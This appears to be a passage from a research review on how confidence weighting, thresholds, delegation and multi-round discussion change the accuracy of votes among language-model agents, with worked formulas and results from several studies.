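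$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\,\bigl(\bar{C}_{\text{good}} - \bar{C}_{\text{bad}}\bigr)$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the $\bar{C}$ terms are the probe's average estimates at good and bad points. The model earns more when the probe can tell promising reasoning from unpromising reasoning, even if the estimates are all too high or too low.

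| Training method | Source of confidence | One sample | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCM | Probe | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.748 | +0.015 |
| GRPO | Probe | 0.629 | 0.719 | 0.723 | +0.004 |
| RLCR | Stated by the model | 0.589 | 0.683 | 0.675 | −0.008 |

Only one method used stated confidence, and it was the only one that lost accuracy. Its confidence scores clustered at a few values, mostly near zero, with a smaller group around 0.5. The median was 0.01, so a single sample at 0.5 could count as much as fifty samples at the median. The paper's explanation is that calibration error is averaged over the whole test, while voting depends on how a model ranks its own attempts at one question.

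That explanation is plausible, but better calibration could explain the pattern equally well, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Average calibration error on the mathematics benchmarks follows the same order as the voting results (0.091 for RLCM, 0.130 for GRPO and 0.189 for RLCR). The margin reward also compares points within one attempt, whereas a vote compares separate attempts, so any improvement in ranking separate attempts is a side effect. Under all three methods, counting votes raised accuracy by 9 to 11 points over a single sample, several times as much as weighting the votes raised or lowered it.

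## When does a confident wrong answer win the vote?

A confident wrong answer wins when it has more weight behind it than the right one. Often this happens because most agents make the same mistake, in which case an unweighted count also picks the wrong answer. In other cases most agents are right, but a few very confident agents who are wrong outweigh them, a filter discards correct votes, or a default setting in the software shifts the result to the wrong answer.

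Suppose $k$ agents give the wrong answer with an average stated confidence of $c_w$, and $m$ agents give the right answer with an average of $c_r$. If the system adds up stated confidence, the wrong answer wins when

$$k\,c_w > m\,c_r$$

### Most agents are wrong and sure of it

If more agents give the wrong answer than the right one, and they are at least as confident, the wrong answer wins under both counting and weighting. For example, if four agents give the wrong answer at 0.90 confidence and one gives the right answer at 0.70, the wrong answer wins 4 to 1 by count, 3.60 to 0.70 by summed confidence, and 8.79 to 0.85 by log-odds weights. It also wins under the highest-confidence rule.

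With summed confidence, a right minority can lose even if it is completely certain. No agent can state more than 1, so $m$ right agents total at most $m$, and $k$ wrong agents win whenever their average confidence $c_w$ exceeds $m/k$. For example, three wrong agents that average more than 0.67 beat two right ones, whatever confidence those two state. Log-odds weights could still let the right answer win, since two right agents at 0.99 total 9.19 and three wrong agents at 0.90 total only 6.59. But log-odds weights are just as sensitive to near-certainty in wrong agents, so a wrong minority can also win.

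Language models make shared, confident mistakes, as Ding's samples from GPT-4.1 showed. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) checked errors by drawing three more answers from the same model. All three repeated the original mistake for four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by Claude Sonnet, including a wrong claim about where the ambulance originated. Different models also share mistakes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got the same problem from the MATH set wrong, the models converged on one wrong answer 53% of the time.

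### Following the surer person

Experiments on people suggest why shared mistakes tend to be confident ones. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had people answer two-option questions alone and rate their confidence. He then paired them for the analysis and took the more confident person's answer to each question. When the task was to spot which of two displays contained an odd item, the answers chosen this way were correct 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair.

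Koriat also ran two tasks in which people compared the lengths of lines or the areas of shapes, and he deliberately included many items that fool most people.

| Items | Better member of the pair | Surer answer | Less sure answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people are right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Most people are wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

Following the surer person helped on the ordinary items, but on the misleading ones the less sure person was more often right. In Koriat's example, if two people disagree about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, the surer one is probably right, but if they disagree about whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney, the surer one is probably wrong.

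His explanation is that people recall a handful of clues, choose the answer that most of them favor, and feel confident to the extent that the clues agree. Suppose 70% of the clues in circulation favor Sydney, and each person recalls three at random. About 78% of people will choose Sydney, and on average 81% of their clues will favor it. For those who choose Canberra, the average will be only 71%. People who choose the popular answer will therefore be more confident on average, whether or not it is right. A later article, *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*, reports the same pattern across a wide range of subjects.

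Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, found that discussion made real pairs more accurate on questions most people get right, less accurate on questions most people get wrong, and more confident in their wrong answers.

Language models show the harmful half of this pattern more clearly than the helpful half. In experiments by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, choosing the most confident of 25 samples lowered average accuracy on the small set from Humanity's Last Exam, where most answers were wrong, and made almost no difference on BoolQ, where most were right. Choosing by confidence may help less with repeated samples from one model than with pairs of people. When Koriat compared two answers given a week apart by the same person, instead of answers from two people, the more confident answer's lead on ordinary items fell from 6.6 points to 2.7.

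### A sure minority outweighs a correct majority

For a wrong minority to win on summed confidence, its agents must be more confident than the others by a large enough factor:

$$\frac{c_w}{c_r} > \frac{m}{k}$$

When votes are weighted by stated confidence, two agents can outvote three only if they are, on average, more than 1.5 times as confident. If every agent states a confidence between 0.8 and 1.0, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, so the three always win. In a panel of nine, four agents at 1.0 can at best tie with five at 0.8. The smallest panel in which a minority could win has eleven agents, with five at 1.0 against six at 0.8 (5.0 to 4.8).

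Weighting votes by stated confidence often barely changes accuracy. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether passages from company accounts met international accounting rules. Each model gave a probability for "complied", "not complied" and "not applicable". On the 8,837 items where the models disagreed and human analysts supplied a label, counting votes was right 64.1% of the time, and choosing the answer with the highest total probability was right 64.2% of the time.

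Both methods did worse than Gemini alone, which scored 73.7%. GPT-4.1 was the main cause. It chose "not complied" on 95.5% of the disputed items, while the analysts chose it on 15.8%. GPT-4.1 was right on 18.3% of these items, with a calibration error of 0.811, which fits an average confidence of about 99%. Its accuracy would be higher on the whole set, because a model that often dissents creates disputes over items it gets wrong. The human labels are also noisy, since the analysts often disagreed on items that several of them labeled.

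An agent that always gives the same answer can do this damage even without high confidence. In a panel of three, its answer wins unless both other agents choose the same alternative. Suppose there are two options and the other agents are each independently right 80% of the time. The panel is then right 96% of the time when the fixed answer is correct and 64% of the time when it isn't. If the fixed answer is correct on 16% of items, the panel scores 69%, compared with 80% for either of the other agents alone.

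Rules with a wider range of weights make it easier for a minority to win. With the 3-2-1 weights that *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* assigns to phrases, one "very confident" agent outvotes two "uncertain" ones. Log-odds weights go much further. If the agents on each side all state the same figure, the wrong answer wins when

$$k\ln\frac{c_w}{1-c_w} > m\ln\frac{c_r}{1-c_r}$$

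One agent with a stated confidence of 0.99 has a log-odds weight of 4.60 and beats three agents at 0.80, whose weights total 4.16. At 0.98, its weight is 3.89 and it loses. A difference of 0.01 can therefore change the result, and language models tend to round the confidence they state.

Under the highest-confidence rule, one agent's confident wrong answer can win, and adding agents can increase the risk. Suppose each agent independently has a 5% chance of giving a wrong answer with 0.99 confidence, and no right answer has confidence above 0.95. The chance that a wrong answer wins because at least one agent gives it with 0.99 confidence is then $1-0.95^n$ for $n$ agents. That is 14% for three agents, 37% for nine and 72% for twenty-five. The example is extreme, because right answers would also sometimes reach 0.99.

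Researchers have rarely seen a minority overturn a correct majority when votes are counted by summed confidence. It happened once in Kota's prediction-market study. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, weighting votes by stated confidence did slightly more harm than good.

In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. The final vote was two to one on 686 of them, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of those, or 25.5%. On yes/no questions, that rate means odds of about 2.9 to 1 against the dissenter, so a dissenter's high confidence justifies overturning the majority only if it is at least 2.9 times as common when the dissenter is right as when it is wrong. The required ratio is somewhat lower when there are more options, because both sides can be wrong.

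### When agents pass on their votes

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, worked out exactly when a minority wins under a rule that lets unsure voters pass on part of their vote. They drew 128 answers per question from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer, keeping a share $\alpha$ of its vote and passing the rest to groups with similar written reasoning. The share $\alpha$ is larger when the group's eight answers agree. The receiving groups split what they receive in the same way, until all the weight has settled on an answer. Confidence here means agreement within a group, not a figure the model states.

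Let $n_A$ groups vote for the majority answer and $n_B$ for the minority answer, with $n$ groups in all. Write $r = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for the ratio of weight passed on to weight kept, and $\lambda$ for the fraction of the passed weight that goes to the other side. If all the groups on a side behave alike, the minority wins exactly when

$$n\,(r_A\lambda_A - r_B\lambda_B) > n_A - n_B$$

The majority loses if it transfers enough weight to the minority to cancel its lead. In one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The majority kept 28.7% of its votes and sent 53.4% of the rest to the minority, while the minority kept 32.7% and sent 48.1% of the rest to the majority. These transfers shift the margin by an estimated 5.4 votes or so, more than the majority's lead of 4, so the minority should win. In the full calculation, the minority's correct answer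 won by 8.94 to 7.06.

Confidence alone would not have changed this verdict. The wrong answer led by 2.87 to 1.96 in the weight that each group kept for itself. The six minority groups won because their reasoning was similar, while the ten majority groups had reached their answer through unrelated reasoning that was often closer to the minority's than to one another's. But the wrong answer would have won if the minority had passed just another four percentage points of its delegated weight back to the majority.

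A majority is safe, however much of its passed weight goes to the other side, if it keeps a large enough share of its own votes:

$$\alpha_A \ge \frac{n}{n+(n_A-n_B)}$$

A 12-to-4 majority needs to keep two thirds, and a 10-to-6 majority 80%.

The formula does not depend on which side is right. On an engineering question, seven groups chose the right answer and seven chose a wrong one. The wrong groups were more internally consistent, so they kept more of their votes and won. Across the 8,099 questions without a lopsided vote, only delegation was right on 366 and only the majority was right on 185. Sakai and colleagues counted every tied majority vote as wrong, so some of those 366 were ties that a coin toss would have settled correctly half the time. On the full test, accuracy was 42.2% for delegation and 40.7% for the majority, and part of that gap probably comes from the ties.

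### Models that use different parts of the scale

Two equally accurate models can have very unequal influence if one habitually states higher confidence. Suppose models A and B answer yes/no questions independently. Each is right 90% of the time on the half of the questions where it is surer and 50% of the time on the other half, so both are 70% accurate overall. Model A states a confidence of 0.95 when it is surer and 0.90 when it is less sure, while model B states 0.75 and 0.55.

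The two models disagree on 42% of questions. A wins every disagreement whether the system picks the most confident answer or sums confidence, so B never changes the result and the panel is right 70% of the time. If the system instead compared each stated confidence with that model's usual level and broke ties at random, the panel would be right 80% of the time, even though the models would have the same information.

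Larger panels have the same problem. In a 2-2 vote with one agent at 0.95 and three at 0.70, the confident agent's side wins by 1.65 to 1.40 when confidences are summed. Under log-odds weights, that agent outvotes the other three together (2.94 to 2.54), so it decides every vote. Even a plain count can give the most confident agent extra influence. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the majority-vote rule breaks ties in favor of the highest confidence score. Four independent agents that are each right 70% of the time tie on 26% of yes/no questions.

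Koriat removed this problem by adjusting everyone's confidence to the same average and spread before pairing people. Language models' scores need the same adjustment. Lee found that average stated confidence ranged from 62 to 88 across six models, while each model's own scores varied little. DeepSeek V4 averaged 88.0 with a standard deviation of 5.2, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 67.7 with a standard deviation of 7.0. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, DeepSeek V4's would be higher in about 99 of 100 comparisons. The highest-confidence rule would almost always select DeepSeek V4's answer, although it was the least accurate of the six models and Fable 5 was the most accurate.

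That last step is a calculation, since Lee didn't combine the models' answers. Adjusting the scales can't help if a model is more confident when it is wrong. In Lee's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when wrong, with correlations between confidence and correctness of −0.14, −0.21 and −0.27.

### A threshold removes hesitant agents

Some systems discard answers below a certain confidence before counting. Suppose three agents give the right answer at 0.75, 0.78 and 0.79, and two give the wrong answer at 0.85 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.8, a 3-2 vote for the right answer becomes a 2-0 vote for the wrong one. If the system reports only the votes it counted, the verdict looks unanimous.

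In a larger panel, the result depends on how many votes on each side pass the threshold. If $k$ agents are wrong and $m$ are right, and shares $s_w$ and $s_r$ of their votes pass, the wrong answer gets more votes on average when $k\,s_w > m\,s_r$. For example, with seven agents right and three wrong, if 30% of the right votes and 80% of the wrong ones pass, an average of 2.1 right votes and 2.4 wrong ones remain.

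*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) reports real examples of this loss, though it measures confidence from the model's token probabilities instead of asking the model to state it. The method draws 512 solutions to each mathematics problem. On one competition set, using one of the confidence measures, keeping only the most confident 10% of solutions lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 85.3%, while keeping 90% gave 89.9%. The paper attributes such losses to rare cases where the model is highly confident in a wrong answer. Strict filtering still did better on average, so the risk is concentrated in a few problems.

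With a weaker model, a confidence filter can favor wrong answers more generally. Sakai and colleagues measured the probability that Qwen3-1.7B assigned to its own answers being true. The quarter of voting groups with the highest scores were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all groups.

The wording of the confidence question can also affect which votes are counted when a panel uses a confidence threshold. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8 solely because the question was worded differently. If each agent's answer independently has that chance of crossing, rewording the question would add or remove at least one vote in 12% to 25% of three-agent panels.

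### Defaults in the software

A voting program needs rules for ties and incomplete replies, and those rules can change the verdict. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues count a missing confidence as 0.5, settle a tied majority as NO or FALSE, and drop answers that their program can't read. They don't report how often these rules changed a result.

The effect of a default confidence depends on the voting rule. Suppose the rule adds up confidences, and three agents are right at 0.90 while two are wrong at 0.96. If two of the right agents omit their confidence and are assigned a default of 0.5, the right side's total falls from 2.70 to 1.90, and the wrong side wins with 1.92. Under log-odds weights, 0.5 has a weight of zero, so an agent that omits its confidence has no effect on the vote. If agents answer on a 0–100 scale and the program fails to convert their figures, a default of 0.5 means half a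 percent.

A fixed tie rule makes the panel more accurate on questions with one answer than on those with the other. If one of three agents fails and the remaining two are independently right 70% of the time, they disagree on 42% of questions. When every tie goes to NO, the panel is right on 91% of questions whose answer is NO and only 49% of those whose answer is YES. The program that reads the replies can introduce a similar bias if it searches for "no" anywhere in the text instead of as a whole word, because it will also find "no" in "know" and "not".

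A program can also count a failed agent as if it had answered. *Defensive Multi‑Agent Scoring* (Romitelli, 2026), a software developer's account of a system that reviews blog posts, describes one agent returning nothing and the program still including its missing opinion in the average. If two reviewers give a post 80 and 85 out of 100 and the failed one counts as 0, the average falls from 82.5 to 55. The error can also make a result look better, because an empty list of problems from a failed agent looks the same as a clean review.

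Romitelli's first repair gave the entire review a failing score whenever one agent failed. The revised design records the failed agent with a score and confidence of zero and leaves it out of the average. The system's agent weights also added up to 1.1, and nothing showed whether the program corrected for this. Without a correction, a post that every reviewer scored at 75 would get 82.5 and pass a threshold of 80.

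### Signs in the votes

Some of these errors leave a pattern in the individual votes, but when agents make the same mistake, their votes look just like wide agreement on a correct answer.

| Condition | Rule affected | Visible sign in the votes | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agents share a confident mistake | All the rules above | None; high agreement and high confidence | Observed often |
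| A sure minority outweighs a correct majority | Confidence-weighted, log-odds, highest-confidence | The verdict differs from the head count | Observed, but rare with summed confidence |
| Unsure voters pass their votes to a wrong minority | Delegation | The verdict differs from the head count, and the majority kept little of its own weight | Observed on one small model |
| One agent gives almost the same answer every time | Majority and weighted votes | That agent's answers hardly vary between questions | Observed in one panel |
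| One model habitually states higher confidence | Highest-confidence, log-odds, close weighted votes, ties broken by confidence | The same model is on the winning side of most disagreements | Different scales observed; effect on verdicts derived |
| A threshold removes hesitant agents that are right | Any vote after filtering | Fewer votes than agents, with most discarded votes on the losing side | Observed with token probabilities; derived for stated confidence |
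| A missing confidence gets a default value | Confidence-weighted, log-odds, thresholds | Many confidences exactly equal to the default | Default documented; effect derived |
| Ties go to a fixed option | Majority vote | Every tied vote has the same verdict | Default documented; effect derived |
| A failed agent counts as a vote | Averages and counts | Zeros or empty replies among the votes | Reported in one working system |

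## What happens when agents see one another's answers before voting?

Agents that see one another's answers before voting usually agree more, but their verdict is often no better than an immediate vote and sometimes worse. In Kota's prediction-market study, accuracy fell to about 76% after the models read one another's reasoning. Discussion seems most likely to help when agents start with different answers and the correct agents state more confidence.

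### One round of discussion

Each agent first answers alone. The system then shows every agent the question again, along with its own answer and the others' answers, usually with their reasoning, and asks for an updated answer. All agents reply at the same time, using the previous round's answers. After a set number of rounds, often two or three, the system takes a vote. Some designs save computation by showing each agent only a few of the others' answers. In another, a central agent reads all the replies and writes the new answer.

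A round can correct wrong answers and spoil right ones. Suppose a share $a$ of agents is right beforehand. If right agents switch to a wrong answer with probability $h$, and wrong agents switch to the right one with probability $b$, the share that is right afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-h) + (1-a)\,b$$

When a share $a$ of agents start out right, seeing one another's answers raises average accuracy only if $b/h$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$, where $b$ is the fraction of wrong agents who correct themselves and $h$ is the fraction of right agents who go wrong. If 80% of agents start out right, $b$ must be more than four times $h$. With $h$ at 10% and $b$ at 30%, accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. The majority verdict can be even more fragile than average accuracy. When five agents are split three to two in favor of the right answer, the verdict flips if one of the three joins the other side.

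### Giving up a right answer

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested discussion among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, three models of very different strength. They formed all ten possible panels of three and gave each panel 100 random questions from each of three tests, CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). They repeated this five times.

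Two rounds of discussion lowered accuracy on CommonSenseQA for all ten panels, on MMLU for seven and on GSM8K for four. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote before and after discussion for six of the panels.

| Panel | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
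| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

The standard errors are mostly around two points, so the small changes mean little, but the larger drops are well above that. One Llama agent working alone scored 55.6% on MMLU. Two Llama agents and a Mistral agent scored 51.8% when they voted immediately and 43.6% after discussion, even though Llama, the stronger model, had the majority. Including a weaker model doesn't always lower accuracy, since the panel with one of each model gained 5.6 points on the same test.

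More agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than the other way round, and the losses grew in the second round. This is partly because a panel that starts mostly right has more right answers to lose. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues also told agents to maximize a payoff earned only for correct answers. This didn't significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

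Wynn and colleagues connect this to a 2024 paper by Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu, who described a "tyranny of the majority" in debates between models. When most agents gave the same answer, the others tended to adopt it, whether or not it was right. Estornell and Liu also made a theoretical argument that a mix of abilities should improve a debate, but the results above often contradict it.

If the minority joins the majority, the verdict stays the same, but unanimity becomes weaker evidence that the verdict is right. For example, if five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their unanimous verdicts before discussion are right 98.6% of the time. If every minority then joins the majority, all verdicts become unanimous, and only 83.7% of them are right.

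### Why discussion may not raise accuracy

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with and without discussion on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medical questions and formal logic. Each panel had five copies of one small model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
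| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Central agent, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently beats a single agent, but after three or more rounds the Qwen panel's average was lower than one agent's. Much of this shortfall came from arithmetic, where an immediate vote got 99% of the problems right and a vote after two rounds of discussion got 76%. When arithmetic and the word problems are excluded, two rounds of discussion raised the Qwen average from 69.1% to 70.3% but still lowered the Llama average, from 66.1% to 64.7%. Du and colleagues had found that debate helped ChatGPT with arithmetic, so the effect varies across models and set-ups.

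To explain the overall result, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as something like an urn of colored balls. Suppose the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. Five agents with such urns each give an answer, and every agent adds one ball for each answer it sees, including its own. On average, three of the new balls are right and two are wrong, which makes nine right balls out of fifteen, or 60% again. A lucky round can raise the share to 73% and an unlucky one can lower it to 40%, but the expected value doesn't move. In general, if the urn holds $S$ balls, the agent sees $n$ answers, and the agents that gave them have an average belief $\bar p_t$ in the right answer, then

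$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}] = \frac{S\,p_t + n\,\bar p_t}{S+n}$$

This equals $p_t$ whenever $\bar p_t = p_t$. A process is a *martingale* if its expected next value equals its current value. In the experiments, the agents' average individual accuracy did stay roughly flat from round to round.

Discussion can make the majority verdict less accurate even when each agent's accuracy stays the same. Five agents who are each right 70% of the time and err independently reach the right verdict 83.7% of the time. If discussion brings them all to the same answer, that figure drops to 70%, because they no longer make different mistakes. This effect alone can't explain the arithmetic results, where accuracy fell to 67% after three rounds, below the 81% that one agent scored alone.

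The proof makes the strong assumption that agents count the answers they see and never judge the arguments, yet better arguments are the usual reason for expecting debate to work. The theorem therefore rules out a gain from trading answers but leaves open whether accuracy improves when one agent finds the flaw in another's reasoning. The flat accuracy in the experiments suggests that small models rarely find such flaws.

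Two modified versions of debate favored the majority's answer. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, and in the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. With two rounds, both raised the Qwen average from 73% to 76%, still slightly below an immediate vote. A third version locked an agent's answer as soon as it was right and reached 82.9% after five rounds, but no working system could do this because it requires the answer key.

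### Telling harmful changes from useful ones

*One Axis, No Brake* (Yibo Hu, 2026) shows why it is difficult to recognize harmful changes of answer without an answer key. A change is harmful exactly when the answer it replaces was right, so a filter that blocks harmful changes and allows the rest has to identify which first answers were right. If the filter uses only signals from the model, such as stated confidence or internal probabilities, its accuracy is limited by how well those signals indicate whether the model was right.

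Hu tested how much models know about their own correctness by having four small open models answer multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Each model then saw a summary of other agents' answers, such as three agents choosing option B, and answered again. The summary always disagreed with the model's first answer and contained no arguments. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. When told that three agents had chosen the reverse, the model switched to their answer.

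The table shows how well the best signals separated right first answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, on all questions and on those where the model changed its answer. The number of changed answers is in brackets.

| Model | ARC, all questions | TruthfulQA, all questions | ARC, changed answers | TruthfulQA, changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.86 (143) | 0.66 (130) |
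| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 (124) | 0.57 (111) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 (78) | 0.61 (79) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.86 (35) | 0.68 (53) |

Hu reports a range of 0.64 to 0.89 across six model families. Larger models were also affected. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.81 on ARC and 0.67 on TruthfulQA. On harder mathematics problems without answer options, two models scored only 0.58 and 0.62.

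More elaborate filters did no better. A confidence threshold caught about 95% of harmful changes, but only by blocking most of the useful ones too. Combining three signals gave a lower AUROC than the best single signal, by 0.05 on average. A classifier that read the model's written reasons for changing its answer scored 0.46, no better than chance.

Hu also pushed the models' internal activity along the direction that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Moderate pushes changed the rates of harmful and useful revisions by nearly the same amount. Without any push, Qwen2.5-3B gave up 96% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones when the summary disagreed, so whether it revised an answer had almost nothing to do with whether that answer was right. The strongest push cut the first rate by 63 percentage points and the second by 30. Hu doesn't consider this a usable filter because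 it blocks many useful changes, but the strongest push would still raise accuracy if more than about a third of the first answers were right.

An imperfect filter can thus be worth having, depending on how common harmful changes are. In the data for the written-reasons test, 333 of 452 changes were harmful, so ignoring the other agents altogether would have prevented more mistakes than it caused. The design raises that share, because a model with a right answer always saw a panel that was wrong. In a real panel, a right agent will more often have others who agree with it. The other 119 changes are labeled "useful", but that label covers every change from a wrong answer, including changes to a different wrong answer.

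### Groups that start mostly wrong

In a second set of experiments, Hu let groups of agents revise their answers over three rounds. Groups that started mostly right reached the right answer on 71% to 100% of TruthfulQA questions and 94% to 100% of ARC questions, depending on the run. Groups that started mostly wrong reached it on at most 32% of TruthfulQA questions and 36% of ARC questions. Groups confidently agreed on a wrong answer on 25% to 55% of the hard TruthfulQA questions and 5% to 18% of the hard ARC questions, so many of the groups that failed apparently did not end in confident agreement.

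A simple model gives the tipping point. Let $p$ be the share of agents that start out right, $\mu$ the share of wrong agents that chose the most popular wrong answer, and $r$ the average confidence of wrong agents divided by that of right ones. If agents move towards the answer with the most confidence behind it, the two leading answers balance when $p = r\mu(1-p)$, which gives

$$p^* = \frac{\mu r}{1+\mu r}$$

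With the measured averages of $\mu = 0.61$ and $r = 0.95$, the tipping point is 0.37. Across the four models it ranges from 0.357 to 0.391, close to where the observed groups switched from mostly ending on the wrong answer to mostly ending on the right one. These values apply only to questions with several options. On a yes/no question, $\mu$ is 1 and the tipping point is about 0.5.

Below the tipping point, the right answer is usually not the most common one, so a vote before discussion would have failed on most of the same questions. In these cases, discussion leads more agents to agree on the wrong answer, which makes it look more trustworthy.

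Larger groups had the same problem, with no improvement between 6 and 24 agents. Mixing models didn't solve it either. A group of three different models scored 60% to 66% on TruthfulQA, while its best member alone scored 71% to 77%. When only a minority had the right answer, that answer lost 71% to 100% of the time, though each run had only 5 to 21 such questions. Models gave up right answers about 2.2 times as often when the other models were unanimously wrong as when they were divided.

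In a simulation of the hardest questions, where at least four in five agents started out wrong, a filter with an AUROC of 0.89 reduced confident wrong agreement from 100% of cases to 41%. Preventing nearly all of it took an AUROC of about 0.96. Hu concludes that the self-knowledge measured in the models leaves the problem largely intact. That conclusion fits the weaker models better than the best one, which would avoid more than half of the failures.

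### Whether the others' confidence matters

Hiding the other agents' confidence made no difference to how often Hu's groups settled on wrong answers. This is probably because wrong agents were about as confident as right ones (0.91 to 1.05 times as confident, depending on the model), so seeing the confidence figures gave an agent little reason to prefer the right answer.

Other experiments suggest that confidence can sway agents when it varies more or when agents express it in their wording. Wynn and colleagues describe a study by Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna in which one model stated a true answer calmly and another argued for a false one with confidence and emotion. A third model, acting as judge, often chose the false answer and did so with high confidence.

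In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how wording affects eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model held a belief about a claim, expressed as a percentage, and received a neutral, assertive, hedged or wordy message stating another agent's percentage. Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate 10,000 agents over thirty rounds. Changing only the wording from neutral to assertive lowered the average final belief of Qwen2.5-7B agents from 0.76 to 0.48.

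Assertive messages lowered the final belief for seven of the eight models, and hedged messages lowered it for six, so assertive wording didn't simply make messages more persuasive. The averages cover true, false and unsettled claims, so a lower belief isn't necessarily less accurate. The evidence on how wording affects whole groups comes only from the simulations, because the experiments with real groups of twelve agents all used neutral messages.

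The choice of model mattered a great deal in those real groups. On false claims, groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents ended with an average belief of 0.73 and groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents with 0.14. In the simulations, four of the eight models came to believe false claims, and for the two smallest, the starting beliefs made no difference to the outcome. In Hu's groups, by contrast, the agents' starting positions largely determined the result. The tasks differ enough to explain this. Hu's agents chose among options after seeing how many others had picked each one, while Dhayalkar's exchanged percentages in pairs. Some models in Dhayalkar's task raised their percentages after almost every exchange, whatever the claim.

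Discussion also changes the confidence that agents state. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each of three speeches, both models privately gave their chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% to 77.7% and then 83.3%, although two opponents' chances should average 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both models finished by giving themselves at least a 75% chance. When models debated copies of themselves and the prompt told them their chance was exactly 50%, the average still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

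These debates had no correct answer, and each model had to defend an assigned side, so the results don't measure accuracy on factual questions. The timing probably also raised the figures, because each model gave its estimate just after writing its speech and before seeing the opponent's speech for that round. Even so, the results are a reason for caution in systems that collect confidence after a discussion. The average debater's confidence would have missed a threshold of 0.8 after the first speech and met it after the third, whichever side it was on.

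Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, make the strongest case for sharing confidence. They changed the usual debate by choosing varied starting answers, which makes it more likely that at least one is right, and by having agents state calibrated confidence and take it into account when revising. These debates beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six benchmarks.

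The urn model shows how confidence could make this difference. Suppose the agent whose urn holds six right balls and four wrong ones sees three right answers and two wrong ones. If it adds 0.9 of a ball for each right answer and 0.6 for each wrong one, because the right agents are more confident, the share of right balls rises from 60% to 62.6%. If the wrong agents are more confident and the weights are swapped, the share falls to 57.4%. Zhu and colleagues prove that updates weighted by calibrated confidence push the expected belief towards the right answer. Their result is compatible with Hu's, since sharing confidence can help only if right agents state more of it than wrong ones.

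### Voting compared with talking until agents agree

Agents can vote after a fixed discussion, or they can seek consensus by talking until enough of them accept one solution. Kaesberg and colleagues compared the two approaches with panels of three Llama 3 8B agents. Consensus scored an average of 2.8 points higher on knowledge tests, while voting scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning tests.

| Test | Voting | Consensus |
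|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7% | 54.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1% | 36.0% |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7% | 31.0% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension, F1 score) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8% | 28.4% |

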